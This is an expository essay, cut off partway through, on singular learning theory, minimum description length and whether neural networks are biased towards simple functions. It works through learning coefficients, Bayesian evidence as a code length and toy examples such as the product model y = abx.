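# Singular learning theory, minimum description length and simplicity bias in neural networks

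## Four meanings of simplicity and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Classical large-sample theory excludes such models. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian learning and set it out in a 2009 book. Several research groups now use it to study neural networks. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how fast the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

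The statistical principle of minimum description length (MDL) is older than singular learning theory and goes back to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. A statistician who follows it chooses the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. MDL is connected to singular learning theory because the learning coefficient appears in formulas for code lengths.

Both bear on the open question of why large neural networks generalise. A large network has enough parameters to memorise its training data, and experiments in 2017 showed that standard image networks will fit even randomly assigned labels. Yet networks trained on real labels predict new data well. One proposed explanation is a simplicity bias, meaning that training tends to arrive at simple solutions among the many that fit the data. The strongest version of this proposal is that networks prefer simple algorithms.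 Whether that is true depends heavily on the meaning of "simple", a word that researchers in this area use in at least four ways.

### Models, losses and training

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of w, a list of d numbers called parameters. A neural network is a parametric model whose parameters are its weights. For each w, it turns an input x into probabilities for the possible outputs y. A language model, for instance, gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment.

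A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters w that is chosen before any data arrive. After n examples, it multiplies the prior weight of each parameter by the probability that parameter assigns to the examples, then rescales the results so that they total one. This gives the posterior. The learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior rather than choosing a single w.

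The loss of a parameter w is the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct output. The training loss is the average over the n examples, and the population loss is the average over the distribution that produces them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, written K(w) here, is the population loss of w minus the population loss of the true distribution. K(w) is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when w reproduces the true distribution. The truth is realizable if some parameter achieves zero. For numerical outputs with standard Gaussian noise, K(w) is half the average squared difference between the network's function and the true one.

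Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by computing the posterior. They start from random weights, draw a small batch of examples, compute the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, move the weights a small step that way, and repeat with a new batch. This produces one parameter setting rather than a distribution over settings.

### A short code for the data

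In the MDL sense, data are simple if a short code describes them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. The coin tosses are almost certainly incompressible, because there are too few short descriptions for most sequences to have one. For any code fixed in advance, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences can have a description more than k bits shorter than the sequence itself. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

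To handle the unbalanced sequence, we need the link between codes and probabilities. A prefix code gives each symbol a string of bits, called its codeword, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. For the symbols a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 01 begins with 0. With a prefix code, a sender can run codewords together without separators.

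Kraft's inequality states which lengths are possible. A prefix code with codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this with intervals. The numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with a given codeword of length L fill an interval of length 2^(−L). If no codeword begins another, the intervals do not overlap, so their lengths add up to at most one. To prove the converse, we sort the desired lengths from shortest to longest, place intervals of the matching sizes side by side starting from 0, and read off the codewords. In the example above, the interval lengths 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 add up to exactly one.

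A probability distribution p therefore supplies a code in which each outcome x has a codeword of −log₂ p(x) bits, rounded up. Rounding up makes each term 2^(−L) no larger than the corresponding probability, so the terms sum to at most one and Kraft's inequality guarantees that the code exists. Conversely, any prefix code defines weights 2^(−L) that behave like probabilities, except that they may sum to less than one. If we design the code for a long sequence as a whole, rounding adds at most one bit in total. If we assign probability 1/5 to a 1 and 4/5 to a 0 in the unbalanced sequence, each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32 bits, so the sequence takes about 7,220 bits instead of 10,000.

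The training loss of a network is thus a code length per example, up to the choice of logarithm. If the data come from a distribution other than the model's, the code is longer than the optimum by K(w) per example on average. The receiver also needs the network to decode the message, so the total length should include a description of the network. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a hypothesis H, such as the network, and then uses H to describe the data D, for a total length of L(H) + L(D|H). A high-degree polynomial that passes through every data point makes L(D|H) small but L(H) large, while a straight line does the reverse.

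The term L(H) is awkward because, as Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another. A preference for short descriptions is therefore arbitrary until someone justifies the code. Much of the later development of MDL, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys, aimed to remove that arbitrariness.

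### A short program

The most general code available is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. The digits of π look random, but a short program prints as many of them as one likes, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. The definition extends to functions with finitely many possible inputs. A function that maps seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output can be written as a table of 128 bits, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the table.

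Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine that runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the two complexities differ by at most a constant that is the same for all sequences and is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for very long sequences, but it may matter a great deal for a particular short one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that if one fixes the sequence first and then picks the two machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every sequence, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the length of a compressed file.

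The Solomonoff prior gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The prior probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that produce it, or equivalently the chance that a universal machine outputs the sequence when coin tosses determine the bits of its program. If the programs form a prefix code, the negative logarithm of this probability equals the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity up to an additive constant, a result that the *Lecture notes* also cover. This is the earlier correspondence between code lengths and probabilities, with programs as the codewords.

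Sterkenburg draws the deflating conclusion from that exchange that every computable predictor can be described as biased towards some sort of simplicity, because each one corresponds to some way of measuring description length. I find this hard to refute.

 The claim that networks favour simple functions therefore has content only once its author has named the description method.

### A large share of the parameters

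In a third sense, a function is simple if a large share of a network's parameter settings compute it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map as the map from each parameter setting to the function the network computes with it. The probability P(f) of each function f can be estimated by drawing parameters at random and counting how often f appears.

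Their small test network has seven yes-or-no inputs and can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. If these were all equally likely, a sample of ten billion parameter settings would almost never contain the same function twice, so any repetition is a sign that the network is biased toward some functions.

By Kraft's inequality, a function's share P(f) also gives it a code length of −log₂ P(f) bits, in a code specific to one architecture and one way of drawing the parameters. The definition doesn't involve programs, so the claim that functions with large shares also have short programs needs separate evidence.

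Counting works when there are finitely many functions. With real-valued outputs, the parameters that implement a single function usually have zero volume, so we instead measure the volume of parameters whose functions are within some error ε of it. The learning coefficient describes how this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

### A small learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. For small ε it follows the law

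V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number of at least one, is the multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. The law holds whenever K is an analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near every point, and λ is then always a rational number. Both facts rest on a deep theorem of Heisuke Hironaka from 1964 about simplifying singular shapes by a change of coordinates. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have a kink and need not satisfy the condition.

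Three loss functions of two parameters show how the law works. The parameters w₁ and w₂ each range from −1 to 1, so the parameter space is a square of area 4.

For K = w₁² + w₂², the nearly optimal parameters form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

For K = w₁², the second parameter has no effect. The nearly optimal parameters form a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full height of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

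For K = w₁²w₂², the condition is that the product |w₁w₂| stays below √ε. The region is a cross along the two axes, with arms that widen towards the centre. Write t for √ε and look at the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. For w₁ below t, every w₂ up to 1 qualifies, which gives an area of t. For w₁ between t and 1, w₂ can go up to t/w₁, and integrating this gives t · ln(1/t). Adding the two pieces and multiplying by four gives

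V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε).

The term with the logarithm dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square at ε = 0.0001 | Bits to specify the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 6.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 4.2 |

The last column is −log₂ of the share, the number of bits needed to single out the nearly optimal region within the square. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve ε when ε is already small and m = 1. That is one bit for the disc and half a bit for the strip. The cross needs slightly fewer bits than the strip because of its logarithmic factor.

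Lau and colleagues also introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), the version of λ that most work on trained networks uses. It is the exponent obtained by counting only the parameters in a small ball around a solution w₀, at which the population loss has a local minimum, and measuring error from the loss at w₀. On the cross, the centre has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while any other point on an axis has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, because close up it looks like a strip. The LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Older measures of flatness lack this property, so rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum look sharp without changing the function.

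A code length can be a property of a data set, a program length of a string, and a share of parameters of a function, given an architecture and a way of sampling parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) depends on the parameter, the model and the data distribution. For the model f(x) = w₁w₂²x, when the true function is zero, the loss is K = w₁²w₂⁴ up to a constant factor. The points (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the zero function, but their LLCs differ. Near (0, 1) the loss behaves like w₁², so the LLC is 1/2. Near (1, 0) it behaves like w₂⁴, so the strip where the loss is below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4.

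If the true function is instead f(x) = x, the same model's solutions lie on the smooth curves where w₁w₂² = 1, and the LLC is 1/2 at all of them. The LLC also depends on the distribution of inputs. The model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ gives the disc when the two inputs vary independently, and the strip when x₂ is zero in all the data.

### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predicted distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. At a true parameter it equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, so if it is invertible, K rises quadratically in every direction. The region K ≤ ε is then close to an ellipsoid with d axes whose lengths are proportional to √ε, so its volume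 is proportional to ε^(d/2). A regular model therefore has λ = d/2 and m = 1, provided the true parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space and the prior is positive there.

Curvature affects only the constant c, so a sharper bowl has a smaller c but the same exponent. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters whatever the true distribution is, so it can't be used to distinguish one solution from another.

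A model that fails either requirement is singular, and neural networks fail both. Exchanging two hidden units together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. In a ReLU network, so does multiplying the weights going into a hidden unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights coming out by the same factor. Each solution therefore lies on a continuous curve of equivalent solutions, and the Fisher information is zero in the direction of the curve. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that for feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights.

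Another source of degeneracy depends on the data. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. A network has many of these free directions when it has more units than the true function requires, and few when it needs them all. The smallest example is the loss w₁²w₂², which comes from a network with one linear hidden unit, incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂, when the correct output is always zero.

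For a realizable truth, λ in a singular model is at most d/2, and it can be much smaller. In the simplest cases, K is a sum of d′ squares and the remaining d − d′ parameters have no effect, so λ = d′/2, half the number of parameters that affect K. This is why many authors interpret 2λ as an effective number of parameters. However, 2λ can differ from the number of curved directions, and it can be a fraction. At the centre of the cross, all second derivatives of K vanish, so there are no curved directions, but 2λ = 1. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, 2λ = 1/2 at the origin.

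### Three claims that need separate evidence

An argument from singular learning theory to a preference for simple algorithms has to establish that Bayesian learning favours a low λ, that a low λ means a simple function or algorithm, and that trained networks behave like Bayesian learners. Writers often conflate these three claims, although the support for them differs greatly.

Bayesian learning provably favours a low learning coefficient. The posterior weight of a region of parameter space depends roughly on how much prior volume lies within 1/n of the best loss, which is about n^(−λ). With n = 10,000 examples and equal losses, a region with λ = 1/2 outweighs one with λ = 1 by about 100 to 1, leaving constants aside. The exact statement is Watanabe's formula for the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data. Its standard form applies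 to large samples and assumes an analytic loss and a realizable truth. With enough data, a better fit outweighs a lower λ, because the formula multiplies a fixed difference in loss by n and a difference in λ by only log n.

It is much less certain that a low learning coefficient means a simple function. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) treat a hypothesis as simpler, relative to a given model, the more parameter volume it takes up at a given error tolerance. This definition links simplicity directly to λ, but it doesn't establish whether the same hypothesis has a short program. Murfet and colleagues report that λ rises with the complexity of the true function in a family of small networks, but they also mean complexity relative to the model.

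The toy model above shows why the qualification matters. With f(x) = w₁w₂²x, the zero function has solutions with λ = 1/4 and the function x does not. If we rewrite the model as f(x) = (1 + w₁w₂²)x, the function x has such solutions and the zero function does not, although neither function has become simpler or more complicated. If real architectures give large volumes to functions with short programs, that is a property of those architectures and has to be demonstrated. A claim about algorithms needs further evidence, because two different algorithms can compute the same function.

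The remaining claim is that networks trained by SGD behave like Bayesian learners. Valle Pérez and colleagues need a similar claim for their guarantees on test error, and they state as an informal assumption that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the parameters with zero training error. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a series of explanatory posts, calls it "very possible" that insights from the Bayesian setting carry over to modern deep learning. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to SGD training remains a conjecture.

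Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, notes growing empirical evidence that SGD prefers singular solutions, despite seeing little reason in advance to expect this, and offers a possible mechanism. Larsson models training as a random motion that follows the slope of the loss, with noise of equal strength in all directions, and studies how it drifts along the set of perfect solutions when the learning rate is very small. The calculation suggests a pull towards points with a lower λ, or with a higher m where λ is equal, and the pull grows without limit near them. Larsson does not prove that the motion converges to this limiting behaviour, and the noise in real SGD is not equal in all directions. The calculation also concerns the training loss on a fixed data set, whereas Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss as the data set grows. Larsson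 leaves a rigorous connection between the two as an open problem.

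## Asymptotic theory: Bayesian evidence as a code length

The claim that Bayesian learning favours a low learning coefficient is the best supported of the three. Its proof concerns the data's marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the length of a code.

### A code that names no parameter

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, is the probability that a model assigns to a data set D before anyone has chosen a parameter:

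p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. This is an average of probability distributions over data sets, so it is itself a probability distribution over data sets. By Kraft's inequality there is a code in which D takes −log p(D), up to rounding. (Real-valued data need a fixed recording precision, which adds the same length under every model.) The sender and the receiver must agree on the model and the prior beforehand, but the message never mentions a parameter.

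The sender can also build this code one example at a time, encoding each example with the Bayesian prediction based on the earlier ones. The total length is the sum of the learner's prediction losses. Watanabe (2022) states in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the expected loss on example n + 1 equals the expected increase in free energy from n to n + 1 examples. The expected redundancy of the code is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the whole data set to the marginal likelihood.

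If two models have equal prior probability, the ratio of their evidences is their posterior odds. The model with the shorter code is more probable, and each bit of difference doubles the odds. Bayesian model comparison and minimum description length (MDL) therefore agree completely as long as MDL uses this code. Balasubramanian's *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* treats the two methods as approximations to a single measure of a model family's complexity.

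### The Occam factor

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, compares two rules that could have produced the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is "add a fixed integer", and the other is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients that also fits all four numbers. If the starting number and the added integer can each be any integer from −50 to 50, the first rule gives the data a probability of 1/101², or about one in ten thousand. The cubic has three fractions to set, and under MacKay's prior it gives the data a probability of 2.5 × 10^(−12). MacKay gives the two rules equal prior probability, so the odds are about forty million to one in favor of the first. The data's code length is about 13 bits under the first rule and 38.5 bits under the cubic.

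The calculation also contains a small case of degeneracy, because MacKay's prior assigns probabilities to numerators and denominators separately. The coefficient −1/11 can therefore also arise as −2/22, −3/33 or −4/44. Across the three coefficients, 32 settings give the same cubic, which makes its code five bits shorter than if only one did.

For a continuous parameter with a uniform prior of width σ₀ and a posterior of width σ₁, MacKay approximates the evidence as

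evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × σ₁/σ₀.

The ratio σ₁/σ₀ is the Occam factor, the share of the prior range that survives the data. Its negative logarithm is the extra code length over the best-fitting parameter. If the prior range is 8 wide and the data narrow it to 0.08, one hundredth survives and the extra length is 4.6 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

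### The regular penalty and where it breaks down

In a regular model, n examples narrow each parameter to a width proportional to 1/√n. With d parameters, the surviving share of parameter space is proportional to n^(−d/2), so the penalty is (d/2) log n. Laplace's method gives a formula for the evidence by replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic around its peak, extending the integral to infinity, and evaluating the resulting Gaussian integral. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, keeps only the two largest terms, the code length at the best-fitting parameter and (d/2) log n. Rissanen derived the same penalty from coding.

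The next term depends on the prior. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, works it out for Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to √det I(w), where I(w) is the Fisher information matrix. If the curvature of the training loss at the best fit ŵ matches the Fisher information, the code length is approximately

−log p(D|ŵ) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + log V, with V = ∫ √det I(w) dw.

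Balasubramanian derives Jeffreys' prior by counting distributions. Two nearby parameters count as one if an observer could not reliably use the data to tell their distributions apart, and the prior gives equal weight to each distinguishable distribution. V therefore measures how many distinguishable distributions the model contains. A model with few parameters can still have a long code if those parameters range over many such distributions.

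The derivation assumes a single best-fitting parameter in the interior of the parameter space, with an invertible matrix of second derivatives. Neural networks violate this assumption. When the best-fitting parameters form a curve or surface, the quadratic approximation is flat along it, so the determinant of the matrix is zero and the Gaussian integral is infinite. If the Fisher determinant is zero at every parameter, V is also zero and log V is minus infinity.

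Murfet and colleagues point out that BIC would almost never select a deep network, because d is so large, and that this conclusion relies on an invalid use of Laplace's method. They also tested Laplace's method on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They froze the early layers after training and compared ways of averaging over the weights of the final layers. The prediction errors from Laplace's method were at least ten times those of the other approximations.

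### The penalty in a singular model

The singular formula comes from sorting parameters by their loss. Let V(t) now be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ t. If K stands in for its noisy estimate from the data, the evidence relative to the true distribution is the average of e^(−nK(w)) over the prior. Since e^(−nK) equals the integral of n·e^(−nt) over all t above K, exchanging the order of integration gives

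∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = n ∫ e^(−nt) V(t) dt.

Only losses of order 1/n contribute much to the right-hand side. Inserting the volume law V(t) ≈ c·t^λ·(log 1/t)^(m−1) and substituting s = nt turns it into

c·n^(−λ) ∫ e^(−s) s^λ (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds ≈ c·Γ(λ+1)·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1),

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant here. The negative logarithm is

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant.

Real data sets add noise to K. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, shows that the average redundancy is at most this noise-free quantity at n, and at least the same quantity at n/2 minus a constant. Halving n changes λ log n only by a constant, so the formula holds on average. The result for individual data sets is harder. The noise, measured relative to √K, becomes 0/0 at the optimal parameters, and Watanabe uses Hironaka's change of coordinates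 to give it a definite value there. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, is an early statement of the formula. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the modern version:

Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here nSₙ is the code length under the true distribution. The theorem requires that the model can represent the true distribution, that the loss is analytic, and that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant multiple of K near the optimum.

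Hironaka's coordinates can also be used to compute λ. In these coordinates, K becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) × …, and the prior density, including the stretching from the change of coordinates, becomes a positive factor times |u₁|^(h₁) × |u₂|^(h₂) × …. Each coordinate with k above zero has the ratio (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest ratio over all the coordinate patches is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share it in one patch. The cross w₁²w₂² is already in this form, and both its ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

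The penalty grows by about λ/n when one more example arrives, and λ/n is also the leading term of the Bayesian learner's expected error, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, when predictions average over the posterior. A single best-fitting parameter has an expected error of C/n. Murfet and colleagues note that C is generally larger than λ in singular models, whereas both equal d/2 in regular models. A low λ therefore does not guarantee an equally low error for a network that ends training with one set of weights.

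### One slope written as a product

The model y = abx + noise, with standard Gaussian noise, has two parameters, so BIC's penalty at n = 1,000 is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats. But the model's predictions depend only on the product ab. When the inputs have mean square one, K is half the squared difference between ab and the true slope.

If the true slope is 1, the solutions lie on the smooth curve ab = 1. At the solution a = b = 1, the matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so one direction is curved and the other is flat. With λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the penalty is about 3.5 nats. If the true slope is 0, the solutions form the cross, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The larger m reduces the penalty by log log 1,000 = 1.9, to about 1.5 nats.

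The extra logarithm comes from the crossing point. Near the axis b = 0, at a fixed value of a, the data confine b to a width proportional to 1/(|a|√n). Summing these widths along the axis gives the integral of 1/|a|, which diverges at a = 0. But the width cannot exceed the range of b, so the integral is cut off at |a| of about 1/√n, leaving a factor proportional to log n. Balasubramanian proposed handling flat directions by choosing coordinates along the valley and multiplying by the valley's volume. This works for the smooth curve ab = 1 but fails at the crossing, where the integral over the valley is infinite.

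The formula omits constants, which matter with only 1,000 examples. In this model, the integral is easy to evaluate in full. The table gives the extra code length compared with using the best-fitting slope, for data sets where that slope is exactly 1 or exactly 0. The first row is for a regular model with two unrelated inputs, where the extra code length is the same for any pair of slopes well inside the prior range.

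| Model and prior | Slope 1: formula | Slope 1: full integral | Slope 0: formula | Slope 0: full integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax₁ + bx₂, a and b uniform on [−2, 2] | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| y = abx, a and b uniform on [−2, 2] | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| y = cx, c uniform on [−4, 4] | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The simpler truth gets the shorter code in the product model, by 1.4 nats rather than the 1.9 in the formula. The last row shows why. The models abx and cx contain the same functions and differ only in how their priors spread over the slopes. If a and b are uniform on [−2, 2], the slope c = ab has the density (1/8)·ln(4/|c|), which is infinite at zero. The product model therefore has a shorter code than cx for slopes near zero. Because the total probability must be one, it has a longer code for slopes above about 1.5 in magnitude.

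The example also shows a weakness of asymptotic formulas. For a true slope of 0.01, λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the same as for a slope of 1. But 1,000 examples can't distinguish 0.01 from 0, and the full integral gives 2.9 nats for both. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out this problem. The learning coefficient and the multiplicity jump as the truth changes, but the evidence for a finite data set does not. Estimating the truth and then plugging in its coefficient therefore gives a poor approximation near a singularity.

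### Coefficients of larger models

In the product model the simpler truth saves only a log log n term. In larger models the saving is in λ itself. Reduced-rank regression, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, is the best-understood example. It has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, and it computes a matrix of rank at most H. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found its coefficient for every true rank r in 2005. When N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N, their formula, with s = H + r, is

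λ = (2sM + 2sN + 2MN − s² − M² − N²)/8,

with m = 1. If s + M + N is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. Setting all three sizes to one recovers the abx results.

With ten inputs, ten outputs and five hidden units, there are 100 parameters, so d/2 = 50. As the true rank rises from 0 to 5, λ is 22, 25.5, 29, 32, 35 and 37.5. At n = 1,000, the leading terms total 150 nats for rank 0 and 259 for rank 5, while parameter counting gives 345. Even at full rank, λ is below 50 because an invertible change of basis in the hidden layer leaves the product of the two weight matrices unchanged.

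Nonlinear networks are harder, and Watanabe's paper on algebraic information geometry gives an upper bound. Suppose the model has K hidden units, M inputs and N outputs, and that K₀ units would suffice for the true function. Then

λ ≤ ½ [K₀(M + N + 1) + (K − K₀)·min(M + 1, N)].

For a network with ten inputs, one output and 20 hidden units, d/2 is 120. If the true function needs only two of those units, λ is at most 21, because each needed unit adds 6 to the bound and each of the 18 spare units adds 1/2. A spare unit adds so little because, when its outgoing weight is zero, its eleven incoming parameters can take any value without changing the output.

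The same argument applies to mixture models, which describe data as coming from several overlapping groups. Suppose a model has K Gaussian groups in M dimensions, with unknown centres and proportions. If the true distribution has K₀ groups, the surplus groups can have proportion zero and any centre, so λ is at most (K₀M + K − 1)/2. Keisuke Yamazaki and Watanabe derived upper bounds of this kind in 2003. For a model with five groups in ten dimensions and one true group, the bound is 7, compared with d/2 = 27.

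Surplus groups can also merge with real ones, which produces a different geometry. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) analyses a three-parameter mixture of two binomial distributions when the true distribution is a single binomial. Near the solution where both groups coincide and have equal proportions, K behaves in suitable coordinates like θ₁² + θ₂⁴, and the third parameter has no effect. Because the two terms involve separate coordinates, their contributions add, and the local coefficient is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, half of d/2 = 3/2. Researchers are still adding models to the list, and *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) gives exact formulas for factor analysis, which explains correlations among many measurements by a few hidden variables.

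In all these cases λ depends on the truth because the truth determines which parameters are idle. When no parameter reproduces the truth exactly, Watanabe bounds the excess code length by the minimum over k of a fit term plus a complexity term. The fit term is proportional to n times the remaining error of the best network with k units, and the complexity term is log n times the bound above with k in place of K₀. The k that minimizes the sum is small for small n and increases as n grows. A large network can thus have the code length of a smaller one until there are enough data to justify the rest of its units.

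### Worst-case codes and Jeffreys' prior

The free energy formula describes typical data from one particular truth. MDL researchers also study codes that perform well on every possible data set. The regret of a code on D is its length minus the length that the best-fitting parameter would give if someone had known it in advance. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) is the code with the smallest worst-case regret. It assigns to D the probability

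p(D|ŵ(D)) / Σ p(D′|ŵ(D′)),

where ŵ(D) is the parameter that fits D best and the sum runs over all data sets D′ of the same size. Its regret is the logarithm of the denominator, the same for every D. In well-behaved regular models this is (d/2) log(n/2π) + log V to leading orders, which matches the Bayesian code under Jeffreys' prior.

NML depends only on the set of distributions in the model, not on how the model parameterizes them. The models abx and cx therefore have the same NML code, so the redundant second parameter in abx does not lengthen the code. With slopes limited to between −4 and 4, the regret at n = 1,000 is about 4.6 nats whether the best slope is 0 or 1, so the preference for a slope of zero disappears.

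Jeffreys' prior has a larger effect on networks. In networks with smooth nonlinear units, the Fisher determinant is zero at parameters that represent a smaller network, so Jeffreys' prior is zero at exactly the singularities that make λ small. Watanabe proves that λ is at least d/2 with this prior. For networks with one hidden layer and a realizable truth, λ is exactly d/2 and m = 1, however few units the truth requires, so the penalty is the same as in BIC and the singularities no longer reduce it. Watanabe concludes that Jeffreys' prior is useful for identifying the true model size, while a prior that is positive everywhere is better for prediction.

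The result does not cover every network. In the product model abx, the Fisher determinant is zero at every parameter, so Jeffreys' prior is zero divided by zero. The prior is also undefined for ReLU networks, because their Fisher matrix is never invertible. A statistician could still spread the prior evenly over distinguishable functions instead of parameters. In the product model, this gives a uniform prior on the slope (the last row of the table), under which a slope of zero has no advantage.

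As MacKay points out, Bayes' theorem ensures that a model which spreads its probability over many data sets gives less to each. It doesn't determine which functions within a model get the short codes. That depends on the map from parameters to functions and on a prior that spreads over parameters, such as the uniform or Gaussian priors commonly put on network weights. Urdshals and colleagues make this choice deliberately and obtain the same penalty from an explicit two-part code. The parameter volume that each function receives is an input to the free energy formula.

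### Other penalties for overparameterized models

Sun and Nielsen (2023), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, try to adapt MDL to large models without using the learning coefficient. They replace the number of parameters with a local dimension, the rank of the Fisher information matrix at a given parameter. They derive a description length in which singular directions contribute negative complexity, so a network can become simpler as its parameter count grows. Half the rank can differ from λ, as it does at the centre of the cross, where no direction is curved and the rank is therefore zero.

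Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Minimum Description Length Complexity in Overparameterized Models*, instead start from the estimator. They define complexity through the best code in a family built from ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large coefficients. For a linear model with independent Gaussian inputs, this complexity grows in proportion to d while d is below n, but only like log d once d exceeds n. It also depends on the singular values of the input matrix and on the signal-to-noise ratio. The theory applies to linear models and kernel methods, where predictions are linear in the fitted coefficients, so it does not cover the crossings and higher-order valleys that arise when a network multiplies its weights together.

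## A two-part code for singular models

The sender of a two-part code must describe a hypothesis before describing the data, whereas the Bayesian code doesn't specify a hypothesis at all. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that two-part codes are generally suboptimal and require the sender to choose a precision for the parameters. This choice is awkward in a singular model, where some parameters matter a great deal and others not at all.

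Urdshals and colleagues prove that the extra cost can stay bounded. Under their assumptions there is a two-part code with redundancy

Rₙ = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

These are the leading terms of the Bayesian code. The sender and receiver can set up the codebook without knowing the true distribution. That distribution determines λ and m, so data from a distribution with a low λ automatically gets a short message.

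### Building the code

The sender and receiver agree in advance on the model, its parameter space W and the number of examples n. The model usually contains a continuum of distributions, but there are only countably many codewords, so the sender has to round. The two sides choose a tolerance ε and a net, which is a finite set of distributions in the model such that every distribution p in the model has a net point p\* with D(p‖p\*) ≤ ε, where D(p‖p\*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to p\*.

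Each net point p\* receives a codeword of length

log [volume of W / volume of the parameters w with D(p_w‖p\*) ≤ ε],

where p_w is the distribution that the parameter w produces. The code treats a net point's share of parameter space as its probability. If one parameter setting in a thousand comes within ε of a net point, the codeword takes about ten bits.

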